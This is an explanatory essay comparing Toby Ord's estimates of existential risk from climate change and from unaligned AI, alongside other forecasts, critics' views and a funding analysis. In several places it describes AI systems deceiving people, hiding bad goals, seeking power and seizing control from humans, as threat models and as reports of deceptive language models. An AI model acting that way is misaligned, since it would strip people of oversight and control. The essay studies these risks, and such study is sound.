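# Climate change as a yardstick for existential risk from AI

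## Ord's table: climate change at 1 in 1,000, unaligned AI at 1 in 10

People who argue that AI could end humanity's future often use climate change as a yardstick, assigning it a much lower probability of doing the same. The best-known pair of estimates comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated that over the next hundred years climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance. Unaligned AI is AI that is more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with human interests.

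The comparison appeals because most people have some sense of how worried to be about climate change but very little of how worried to be about AI, and putting both risks on one scale looks like a quick way to find out. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) wrote that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice", though he knew that many intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. He had just agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, and wanted to find out how worried he ought to be.

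### What the numbers measure

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* lists three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Existential risk is the probability of any existential catastrophe, while extinction risk is only the probability that every human dies. A commenter on the forum post *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* describes an existential catastrophe that humans survive: people regress to a pre-industrial state and never reindustrialise, perhaps because earlier generations used up the easily accessible coal.

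Mass death alone does not count as an existential catastrophe. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord gives the example of the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people but did not destroy civilisation even there. By the same standard, if climate change killed hundreds of millions of people but humanity eventually recovered, it would not count towards Ord's 1 in 1,000.

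Ord also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. This matters for climate change because its effects lag far behind its causes. If emissions this century made an unrecoverable collapse in the 2300s unavoidable, Ord would count the catastrophe as happening this century.

### The hundredfold ratio

These are the rows of Ord's table that bear most on the comparison:

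| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI is 100 times his estimate for climate change. On these figures, AI accounts for roughly 60% of all existential risk this century, and climate change for well under 1%.

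Ord's table covers only existential catastrophe, which excludes most of the damage that people expect from warming, so the ratio does not rank the two risks by overall harm. Even a 1 in 1,000 risk is significant when the stakes are this high. Gowers estimates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Likewise, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change would mean eight million expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born.

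The ratio is also much less exact than it looks. In the table's caption, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warns that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the climate figure is three times too low and the AI figure three times too high, the ratio is about 11. If both errors are reversed, it is 900. MichaelA, a forum writer who admires the book, finds even a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for this subject and thinks that uncertainty over orders of magnitude may still be appropriate. That seems right, at least for the risks in the table that have no track record.

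Another caveat is that Ord's figures allow for people recognizing the dangers and acting on them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that without that allowance, the total risk would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. He mainly had in mind responses to AI and engineered pandemics, where he expected near misses to alarm people. So if the world ignored the problem, the AI figure would presumably be well above 1 in 10, and the gap with climate change would be even wider.

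### Climate change as a risk factor

Ord's climate row covers direct risk, the chance that climate change causes the catastrophe by itself. Climate change also carries an indirect risk because it could make another threat, such as war, more likely or worse. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that raises existential risk from other sources without being the final cause. He measures a risk factor by estimating how much lower total existential risk would be without it. He guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, or roughly 1 in 60 in absolute terms.

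Ord guessed that the indirect risk from climate change was between 0.1% and 1%. If that range replaces the direct figure, the ratio of AI risk to climate risk drops from 100 to somewhere between 10 and 100. He was mainly thinking of strain on governments and on relations between them, which would leave them less able to deal with anything else. If that strain raised the risk from AI by a tenth, it would add about one percentage point, the top of his range.

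Ord was more sceptical of scenarios that combine two disasters. Suppose extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the natural pandemic risk at only 1 in 10,000, so the combination adds less than 1 in 20,000. Climate change matters as a risk factor mainly when it worsens a risk that is already large. Ord called these figures very rough and said he would welcome a scarier case from someone who had worked one out.

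### How Ord reached 1 in 1,000

Ord began the book expecting to show fairly easily that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, but he found this harder than he had thought.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It would be about 1.2°C without feedbacks, but water vapour, clouds and other feedbacks raise it and make it hard to estimate. When Ord was writing, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave that range a two-thirds probability, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so if humanity's emissions end up causing between one and two doublings, the range for warming runs from 1 × 1.5 = 1.5°C to 2 × 4.5 = 9°C.

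Ord also considered extreme warming beyond that range. Permafrost and methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor, each hold more carbon than humanity has emitted so far. Scientists expect any release to be partial or very slow, but Ord could find no firm upper bound. According to modelling he cites, burning all known fossil fuels, about 5,000 gigatons of carbon, would cause 9 to 13°C of warming. He also looked at a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away. A paper in *Nature* found this impossible at any level of carbon dioxide, but some models allow a lesser version with about 40°C of warming. Ord expects neither, but he could not rule them out as firmly as he had hoped.

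Ord found almost no way for heat on this scale to end humanity's prospects. At 10°C of warming, parts of the world would become uninhabitable, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would fare much better. He looked at models up to about 20°C and still saw substantial habitable areas. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he didn't "know of any effect that could plausibly cause" extinction or permanent collapse.

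Ord said the 1 in 1,000 came mainly from the possibility of a mechanism nobody has thought of, so it is not the product of an emissions forecast, a sensitivity estimate and a damage model. His precedent is nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Scientists did not identify this effect until the early 1980s, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. Warming at a rate that may have no parallel in Earth's history could have a similarly unexpected effect. That possibility is a reasonable ground for not putting the risk at zero, but it gives much less guidance on whether to put it at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

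### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI comes from two estimates. He gave a 50% chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century. He also gave an 80% chance that, if this happens, humanity stays in charge of its future through the transition, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives 10%.

Ord had some outside support for the first factor. He said that the typical AI expert put the chance at about 50%, as did the public in surveys. For the second, he argued that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their cognitive abilities, and that people are now trying to build something that would take that advantage away. The researchers working to align such systems with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Ord saw no reason to start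 from near-certainty that humans would keep control, and thought a reasonable starting point could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

A sceptic will notice that Ord gives a very small number for one risk and a very large one for the other, though both estimates rest on ignorance. Ord replies that the two kinds of ignorance differ. Scientists have looked for a route from warming to permanent collapse and not found one. He believes there is such a route for AI, because a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to deceive people and seize control from them. He said he would be a lot less concerned without those arguments. Whether they justify a one in five chance of failure is a matter of judgement, and Ord did not claim otherwise. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for the whole AI risk was "not all that different" from his own and would call for much the same action.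 That estimate would, however, reduce the ratio of AI risk to climate risk from 100 to 20.

Two further points limit what the 1 in 10 can be used to show. Ord said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." An AI that had seized control might well keep humans alive, and he would still count their loss of control as an existential catastrophe. The label "unaligned AI" is also vague. MichaelA could not tell whether it covers cases where an AI faithfully serves a power-hungry group or destabilizes the balance between nuclear powers. If Ord left those out, his total for AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

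### An earlier table

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the two hazards on one chart before Ord did, in Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (February 2015). They gave two probabilities for most hazards. The first was for an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The second was for an "infinite threshold", a disaster big enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact.

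| Hazard | Period | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 200 years | 5% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 100 years | 0–10% | 0–10% |

Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same figures at the threshold and the final stage because they thought an AI capable of crossing the threshold would probably reach the final stage too. They thought climate change could cross the threshold and still be far from the final stage. Their climate change figure is therefore in the middle of the AI range at the threshold, but far below the top of it at the final stage. The difference between the two risks depends heavily on how bad an outcome has to be before it counts.

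A 0.01% risk spread evenly over two centuries is 1 in 20,000 per century, so Ord's later climate figure is twenty times as high. His AI figure matches the top of the 2015 range, but this is weak confirmation. Pamlin and Armstrong described their AI numbers as guesstimates, drawn from a small group that included many AI enthusiasts. They also listed Ord as a contributor, and he and Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute.

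### What Ord has changed since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that existential risk from climate change had gone down, for two reasons. First, many of the direst predictions assumed RCP 8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, but the world is clearly not on it and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. Second, after some forty years with hardly any change, the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C, and it now gave a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C. The 80,000 Hours profile *Climate change* explains that the IPCC reached these estimates by combining the physics of feedbacks with the temperature record since 1800 and evidence from the distant past.

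The narrower range for climate sensitivity removes good outcomes as well as bad ones, but existential risk depends on the worst outcomes. Ord pointed out that people reduced the danger by lowering emissions, whereas the news on sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

John Halstead's research report *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), published by What We Owe the Future, put the most likely warming on current policy at around 2.7°C, down from the 4°C that had once seemed likely. It also found that the chance of 6°C had fallen from more than 10% to well below 1%. Ord's climate figure need not fall by the same proportion, because it came mainly from mechanisms nobody has identified, some of which might not require 6°C of warming.

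Ord called the picture on AI mixed. The leading systems had shifted from agents trained to win games to language models, which were not inherently agents and had learned from a vast amount of writing about human values. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. He gave no new probabilities for any hazard because he thought the original figures were heavily rounded and no risk had changed enough to alter them.

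Some of the reasons for reassurance have since weakened. By November 2025, according to the episode summary in Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), Ord was describing language models that had become goal-seeking, and at times deceptive, through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI capable of taking over the world, was 2038. An even chance by 2038 implies a better than even chance by 2120, so the 50% in the original calculation now looks low. Raising it to 90% while keeping the one in five chance of failure gives 18%. Ord was also calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which would lower the figure if governments agreed to one and it held.

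## Whether the two numbers can be compared

Ord estimated both the climate risk and the AI risk himself, for the same kind of event over the same hundred years. Few other pairs of estimates meet those conditions. Some forecasters considered only extinction, while others included any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Some also set no time limit. Combining a climate figure from one source with an AI figure from another can therefore produce almost any ratio.

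### Other estimates of each risk

80,000 Hours guesses in its profile *Climate change* that warming has less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing extinction directly, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it by making other threats worse. An earlier version gave 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the research report for *What We Owe the Future*, John Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was also around 1 in 100,000.

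Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) collected estimates from superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate short-term predictions in forecasting tournaments. They gave a combined 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary but possibly not sufficient cause of human extinction by 2100. That is ten times Ord's figure for direct risk, but it poorly reflects most of the individual estimates. All but one forecaster answered between 0 and 1%, and the median of those answers was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. The remaining forecaster answered 10%. Rounding and that one high answer probably explain most of the 1%.

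For AI, the nearest counterpart is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. After months of debate, the two groups still differed by roughly a factor of ten, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither had materially moved the other.

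In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about a milder event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

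| Estimate from | Event | Period | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction directly from climate change | None stated | Guess from climate science | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction indirectly from climate change | None stated | Guess scaled up from the direct figure | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction directly from climate change | All time | Several models | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
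| Halstead | Existential catastrophe indirectly from climate change | None stated | Model of great-power war | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Good Judgment | Extinction with climate change as a necessary cause | By 2100 | Combined superforecasts | 1% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median after debate | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median after debate | 3% |
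| 2026 panel, experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median survey answer | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

### How the ratio moves

The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about 4 times Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is 1,000 times 80,000 Hours' 1 in 10,000 for climate change. Both pairs are badly matched. The first compares extinction from AI with any existential catastrophe from climate change, so it leaves out the futures Ord worries about in which an AI takes control and people survive. The second compares any existential catastrophe from AI with only extinction from climate change.

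Even superforecasters' answers produce very different ratios. Climate change is the larger risk by a factor of about 2.6 if one uses Good Judgment's combined 1%, but AI is the larger risk by a factor of almost 700 if one uses the 0.00055% median. It is better to compare extinction risk for both and include climate change's indirect effects. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% for AI are then 38 and 300 times 80,000 Hours' 1 in 10,000 for climate change. Ord's ratio of 100 falls between them, though this is partly luck, since 80,000 Hours gives no end date and Halstead's lower figure for indirect effects would multiply both ratios by ten.

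The AI estimates are a good deal higher when they include catastrophes short of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at about 2%, and its experts put it at 12%. 80,000 Hours does not think climate risk would match AI risk under this looser definition. It considers more than a billion premature deaths extremely unlikely even in the worst 1% of climate scenarios, and expects any such toll to build up gradually.

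The length of the period matters too. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Their estimates rose to 40% and 30% when they considered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. A sceptic who gives a tiny figure for this century may therefore mainly think that the danger is further off.

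### Counting the indirect risk

Written as a formula, Ord's measure of a risk factor is:

The factor's contribution is the chance of existential catastrophe with the factor at its present level minus the chance with the factor at its lowest level.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that climate change adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war this century, and such a war adds 5 percentage points to existential risk. Climate change would then add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, to existential risk through war, even if warming itself could not end civilisation. That is as large as Ord's whole estimate for climate change.

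Nobody has measured either input. 80,000 Hours thinks that crop losses, migration and water scarcity could raise tensions in places such as Kashmir, but calls the link to large wars speculative. Halstead finds it hard to see climate change as an important driver of war between the United States and either China or Russia, but somewhat easier for India and Pakistan. If a war adds 5 percentage points to existential risk, Halstead's 1 in 100,000 implies that climate change adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of war, a hundredth of the figure in the example. There is more agreement on the second link. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a year-long war between major powers would greatly change the worried group's estimates of AI risk, perhaps because that group expects war to speed up investment in AI.

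80,000 Hours starts from its estimate of the direct risk and guesses that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude higher. The earlier version of the profile allowed only one order of magnitude. I see no reason for the two risks to be linked like this, since a hazard that could never kill everyone directly might still cause wars.

One of Good Judgment's forecasters worked hazard by hazard instead, estimating the probability that each would cause extinction by 2100 and the share of those cases in which climate change would be a necessary condition. For AI, the estimates were 1 in 100 and 1%, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. Adding nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the other hazards brought the total to 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000. With this method, a higher estimate of AI risk also raises the estimate for climate change. If AI risk is 1 in 10, as Ord thinks, the same 1% share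 gives climate change a risk of 1 in 1,000 through AI alone, so AI risk can be at most 100 times climate risk.

Defenders of the usual ranking reply that AI and pandemics are risk factors too. A pandemic can worsen relations between states, and AI can do so in more ways than warming can. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two more of the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. For climate change to pose the greater overall risk, its indirect effects would have to exceed AI's by more than AI's lead in direct risk. No estimate above comes close to showing that climate change meets this demanding condition.

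### What stands behind each number

The low climate figures start from physics. The highest estimate of recoverable fossil fuel that 80,000 Hours found is 2,860 gigatonnes of carbon, well below the 5,000 in the modelling Ord cited. Burning all 2,860 gigatonnes would bring a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C of warming by 2100. One disputed study suggests that very high carbon dioxide levels could break up clouds over the oceans and add another 8°C. 80,000 Hours takes about 13°C as its worst case. At that level, outdoor work in the tropics would be impossible for most of the year, and one expert it consulted expected hundreds of millions of deaths. Large areas would still be habitable.

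Scientists can check much of this against measurements and the distant past. They have far less evidence about how a hotter planet would affect the behaviour of governments and armies. *The most important climate change uncertainty* points out that a model that leaves out war and mass migration cannot give a reasonable estimate of the chance of collapse. It adds that this is no reason to think the chance is high. The physics is therefore much better evidence for a very low direct risk than for any particular estimate of the indirect risk.

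Forecasters of AI risk judge systems that nobody has built, but their shorter-term predictions about AI provide a partial check on their judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several systems achieved perfect scores. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

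The tournament's superforecasters linked faster AI progress to greater danger, though one does not by itself imply the other. Their estimate of AI extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Their 0.38% estimate therefore probably rests partly on an expectation of slower AI progress than has occurred. Later forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was close on most of the survey's benchmarks. Short-term accuracy also does not show whose risk estimates to trust, because the tournament's more accurate short-term forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

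### The public survey

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who at first gave answers much like the specialists'. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer again, this time as odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, a drop of almost six orders of magnitude.

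The examples changed along with the switch from percentages to odds, and they may have contributed more to this effect, which people often attribute to the switch. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest number still listed, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. Karger did not know whether the examples had corrected people's answers or biased them downward.

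The institute had not tried the same test on experts or superforecasters when Karger spoke in 2024. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees argued that these groups would be less affected, since experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be a factor of a thousand. Such an effect is a particular problem for comparisons between climate change and AI, because writers tend to give the climate risk as odds and the AI risk as a percentage. Ratios from a single survey may be less affected. The public's estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of its estimate of total extinction risk before the change and 50% after it, although both estimates had fallen sharply.

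### Critics who think the climate figure is too low

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in "Climate Endgame" (2022) that researchers had dangerously neglected the chance of warming leading to worldwide collapse or even extinction. They called for research on extreme warming and on how climate damage could set off conflict or political breakdown, but did not estimate how likely extinction was. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise climate figures, especially for indirect risk, but it does not show how far to raise them. Halstead replies that the extreme emissions scenarios have become much less plausible and that models of climate damage have improved.

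In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker goes further and accuses writers such as Ord of playing down what extreme warming could do. Becker relies mostly on two scientists, and defenders of the low figure respond that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction. They also question some of the most alarming research, such as Richards and colleagues (2023), which estimated about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100 with 8 to 12°C of warming but assumed that cropland would not change in amount or location. Even that toll would leave billions of people alive, so on its own it would not be an existential catastrophe.

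### Critics who think both figures are too high

The philosopher David Thorstad holds that existential risk is much lower than many leading effective altruists believe. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) Thorstad's blog series "Exaggerating the risks" takes Ord's climate figure as its first case study. If Halstead's 1 in 100,000 is right, Ord's climate figure is a hundred times too high, and a reader might reasonably question his AI figure too.

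The tournament gives this suspicion some support. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that a person's general outlook affects all their estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so a shared outlook could also have raised the experts' median.

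But an error in the climate figure does not imply an equally large error in the AI figure. Ord's climate figure is mostly an allowance for unknown mechanisms, and cutting it a hundredfold changes the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting the AI figure by the same factor would take it from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. If Ord's 50% chance of building something smarter than humans is kept, the chance of losing control would have to fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500, which only an argument about AI could justify. If only the climate figure is inflated a hundredfold, correcting it raises the ratio of AI risk to climate risk from 100 to 10,000.

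Thorstad also makes an argument about AI that does not depend on climate change. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this usefulness is not enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but other values rule out robbing a bank to get it. One would also have to show that many AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor a prominent set of mathematical theorems establishes this.

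One of those informal arguments is that developers may give an AI a badly specified goal. In a well-known example, a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it on moral grounds. The answer is evidence that such a model understands what people want, and counts against the crudest versions of the worry. It is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act, because an AI hiding bad goals would give the same answer. Thorstad grants that an AI with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

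Ord's estimate also depends on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. Someone can put the chance of losing control at one in five and still think that AI systems will probably not seek power on that scale. Thorstad's objections are a reason to lower that chance, but they do not give a new number.

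## From probabilities to funding and careers

Ord's ratio of 100 compares the size of two risks, but a donor or a student choosing a career needs to know how much one more dollar or worker would reduce each risk. Some large problems already have so much money and talent that another contribution adds little, and some hardly respond to effort at all.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, published in 2024, 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how large they are, how neglected they are and how much progress people can make if they try. Effective altruists often write these three factors as a product:

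Good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first term is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $10 million field by 10% and those of a $640 billion field by 0.00016%.

The simplest version assumes that the two problems are equally solvable and that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending removes the same share of the original risk. If R is the risk, S is current spending and k is a constant, the total benefit is k × R × ln(S), and the benefit of one more dollar is k × R / S. The value of an extra dollar is therefore proportional to risk divided by current spending. To compare AI with climate change, one multiplies the ratio of the risks by the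 ratio of the spending:

Value of an AI dollar ÷ value of a climate dollar = (AI risk ÷ climate risk) × (climate spending ÷ AI spending)

The same reasoning applies to careers. 80,000 Hours expects the 100,000th person working on a problem to have less impact than the 100th, other things being equal, because earlier workers have already taken the best opportunities.

### What counts as spending

The figures people often use for this calculation come from 80,000 Hours' profile *Climate change* and are now old. The profile puts climate spending at over $640 billion a year and spending on AI risk at $10–50 million. Climate spending was therefore 12,800 to 64,000 times as large, a ratio far higher than Ord's 100. If the two ratios are multiplied, an extra dollar for AI is worth between 1.3 million and 6.4 million times as much as an extra dollar for climate.

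The profile also puts climate philanthropy at $5–10 billion a year. If only philanthropy counts, the spending ratio shrinks to between 100 and 1,000.

All of these totals have since grown. The Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group, estimates that climate finance reached $2.1 trillion in 2025. Foundations and individuals gave an estimated $11.7–18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). For AI safety, the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice.

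| What counts as climate spending | Climate, per year | AI safety, per year | Spending ratio | Multiplied by Ord's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, old figures | Over $640 billion | $10–50 million | 12,800–64,000 | 1.3–6.4 million |
| Philanthropy, old figures | $5–10 billion | $10–50 million | 100–1,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Everything, 2025 | $2.1 trillion | $566 million | About 3,700 | About 370,000 |
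| Philanthropy, 2024 for climate and 2025 for AI | $11.7–18.4 billion | $566 million | 21–33 | 2,100–3,300 |
| Everything, 2025 for climate and 2026 for AI | $2.1 trillion | $1.85 billion | About 1,100 | About 110,000 |
| Philanthropy, 2024 for climate and 2026 for AI | $11.7–18.4 billion | $1.85 billion | 6–10 | 600–1,000 |

Counting only philanthropy instead of all climate finance cuts the result by a factor of between 64 and 180, about as much as treating the two risks as equal would. Anyone who argues from neglectedness therefore has to defend the funding total they use at least as carefully as the probabilities.

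The right total depends on the purpose. More than $1.2 trillion of the climate finance in 2024 was private investment, and households spent $332 billion on things like electric cars and heat pumps. These purchases use up some of the easy opportunities to cut emissions, but a household buying a heat pump is not competing with a donor who wants to fund research into how warming might start wars. A broad total for climate should also be compared with a broad total for AI, and Manifund's list leaves out government spending and the AI companies' own safety research.

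Because AI safety funding has grown, the case for prioritizing AI risk now also depends much more on the disputed probabilities. On the old figures, the spending ratio was at least as large as Ord's risk ratio, even when only philanthropy was counted. In the last row of the table, the spending ratio is between 6 and 10.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

The older profile recommended work on climate change but ranked it below 80,000 Hours' highest priorities. In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved it further down, to a list of "other pressing problems" that also includes global health. One reason was that estimated annual climate finance had risen from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion, about ten times the funding for biosecurity. Another was that climate policy and cheaper clean technology had made extreme warming less likely. 80,000 Hours also thought that AI, pandemics and nuclear war were much more likely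 than climate change to cause extinction.

80,000 Hours still wants total climate funding to rise, still lists climate jobs and does not tell people in the field to leave it. Its advice is for individuals who can choose between problems, and it takes as given how everyone else spends their money. It also says that personal fit matters.

Someone might still choose climate work because warming could lead to a great-power war. 80,000 Hours replies that they could work on preventing war directly, for instance by reducing the chance of an accidental nuclear launch. It concedes that cutting emissions might be the better way to prevent a war, but thinks tackling threats as directly as possible is a good rule of thumb.

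Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that much of climate policy, technology and the path of emissions may be settled within 10 to 15 years, while people usually do their best work after at least a decade in a field. A student starting now could arrive too late, but this concern doesn't apply to donors, who can still give today. The same argument could count against a long training in AI safety if transformative AI is only a few years away.

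### How large donors divide their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so at most about a third went to this work.

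Coefficient Giving also reports that its main constraint is staff time and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an extra skilled worker may now be worth more to AI safety than the spending figures suggest, and an extra dollar may be worth less.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work to reduce existential risk from AI, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round. Manifund reports that the fund set aside another $2–4 million for a round on climate change. That is 3–6% of the two rounds combined, whereas climate change makes up only 0.6% of the total risk in Ord's table.

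Some prominent donors have pulled back from climate work, but reports from 2026 do not show them moving to AI safety. According to *Jeff Bezos' $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (2026), the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is winding down its climate giving, and Bill Gates has trimmed staff at his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy. Zuckerberg and Chan wrote in *An update from our founders* that they were "going all in on AI-powered biology", which means using AI to study disease. Gates has promised nearly all his wealth to the Gates Foundation, which Fortune (2026) describes as focused mainly on health care and disease research.

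Other donors, including the foundations of Sergey Brin and Steve Ballmer, have increased their climate giving. MacKenzie Scott gave more than $1 billion to environmental groups in 2025. ClimateWorks sees signs that climate philanthropy as a whole held steady or grew that year.

A larger change may come from fortunes made in AI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) values at around $70 billion. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. It is unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and it plans to continue much of its safety research inside the company.

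PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that the new wealth could support $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If 12–32% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive as much as the low estimate for climate philanthropy. AI safety would then no longer be more neglected than climate change, at least by donors.

### Average and marginal dollars

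The formula uses a field's total spending to estimate what one more dollar would do, but the best available project may be far better than the average one. *Climate change* gives an example. Halving your own emissions saves 2–10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks a $10 donation to a carefully chosen climate fund could save more. That implies a cost below $5 a tonne, and perhaps below $1, while some other ways of cutting emissions cost $100 a tonne or more. A climate donor who chooses carefully might therefore achieve 20 to 100 times as much as one who doesn't.

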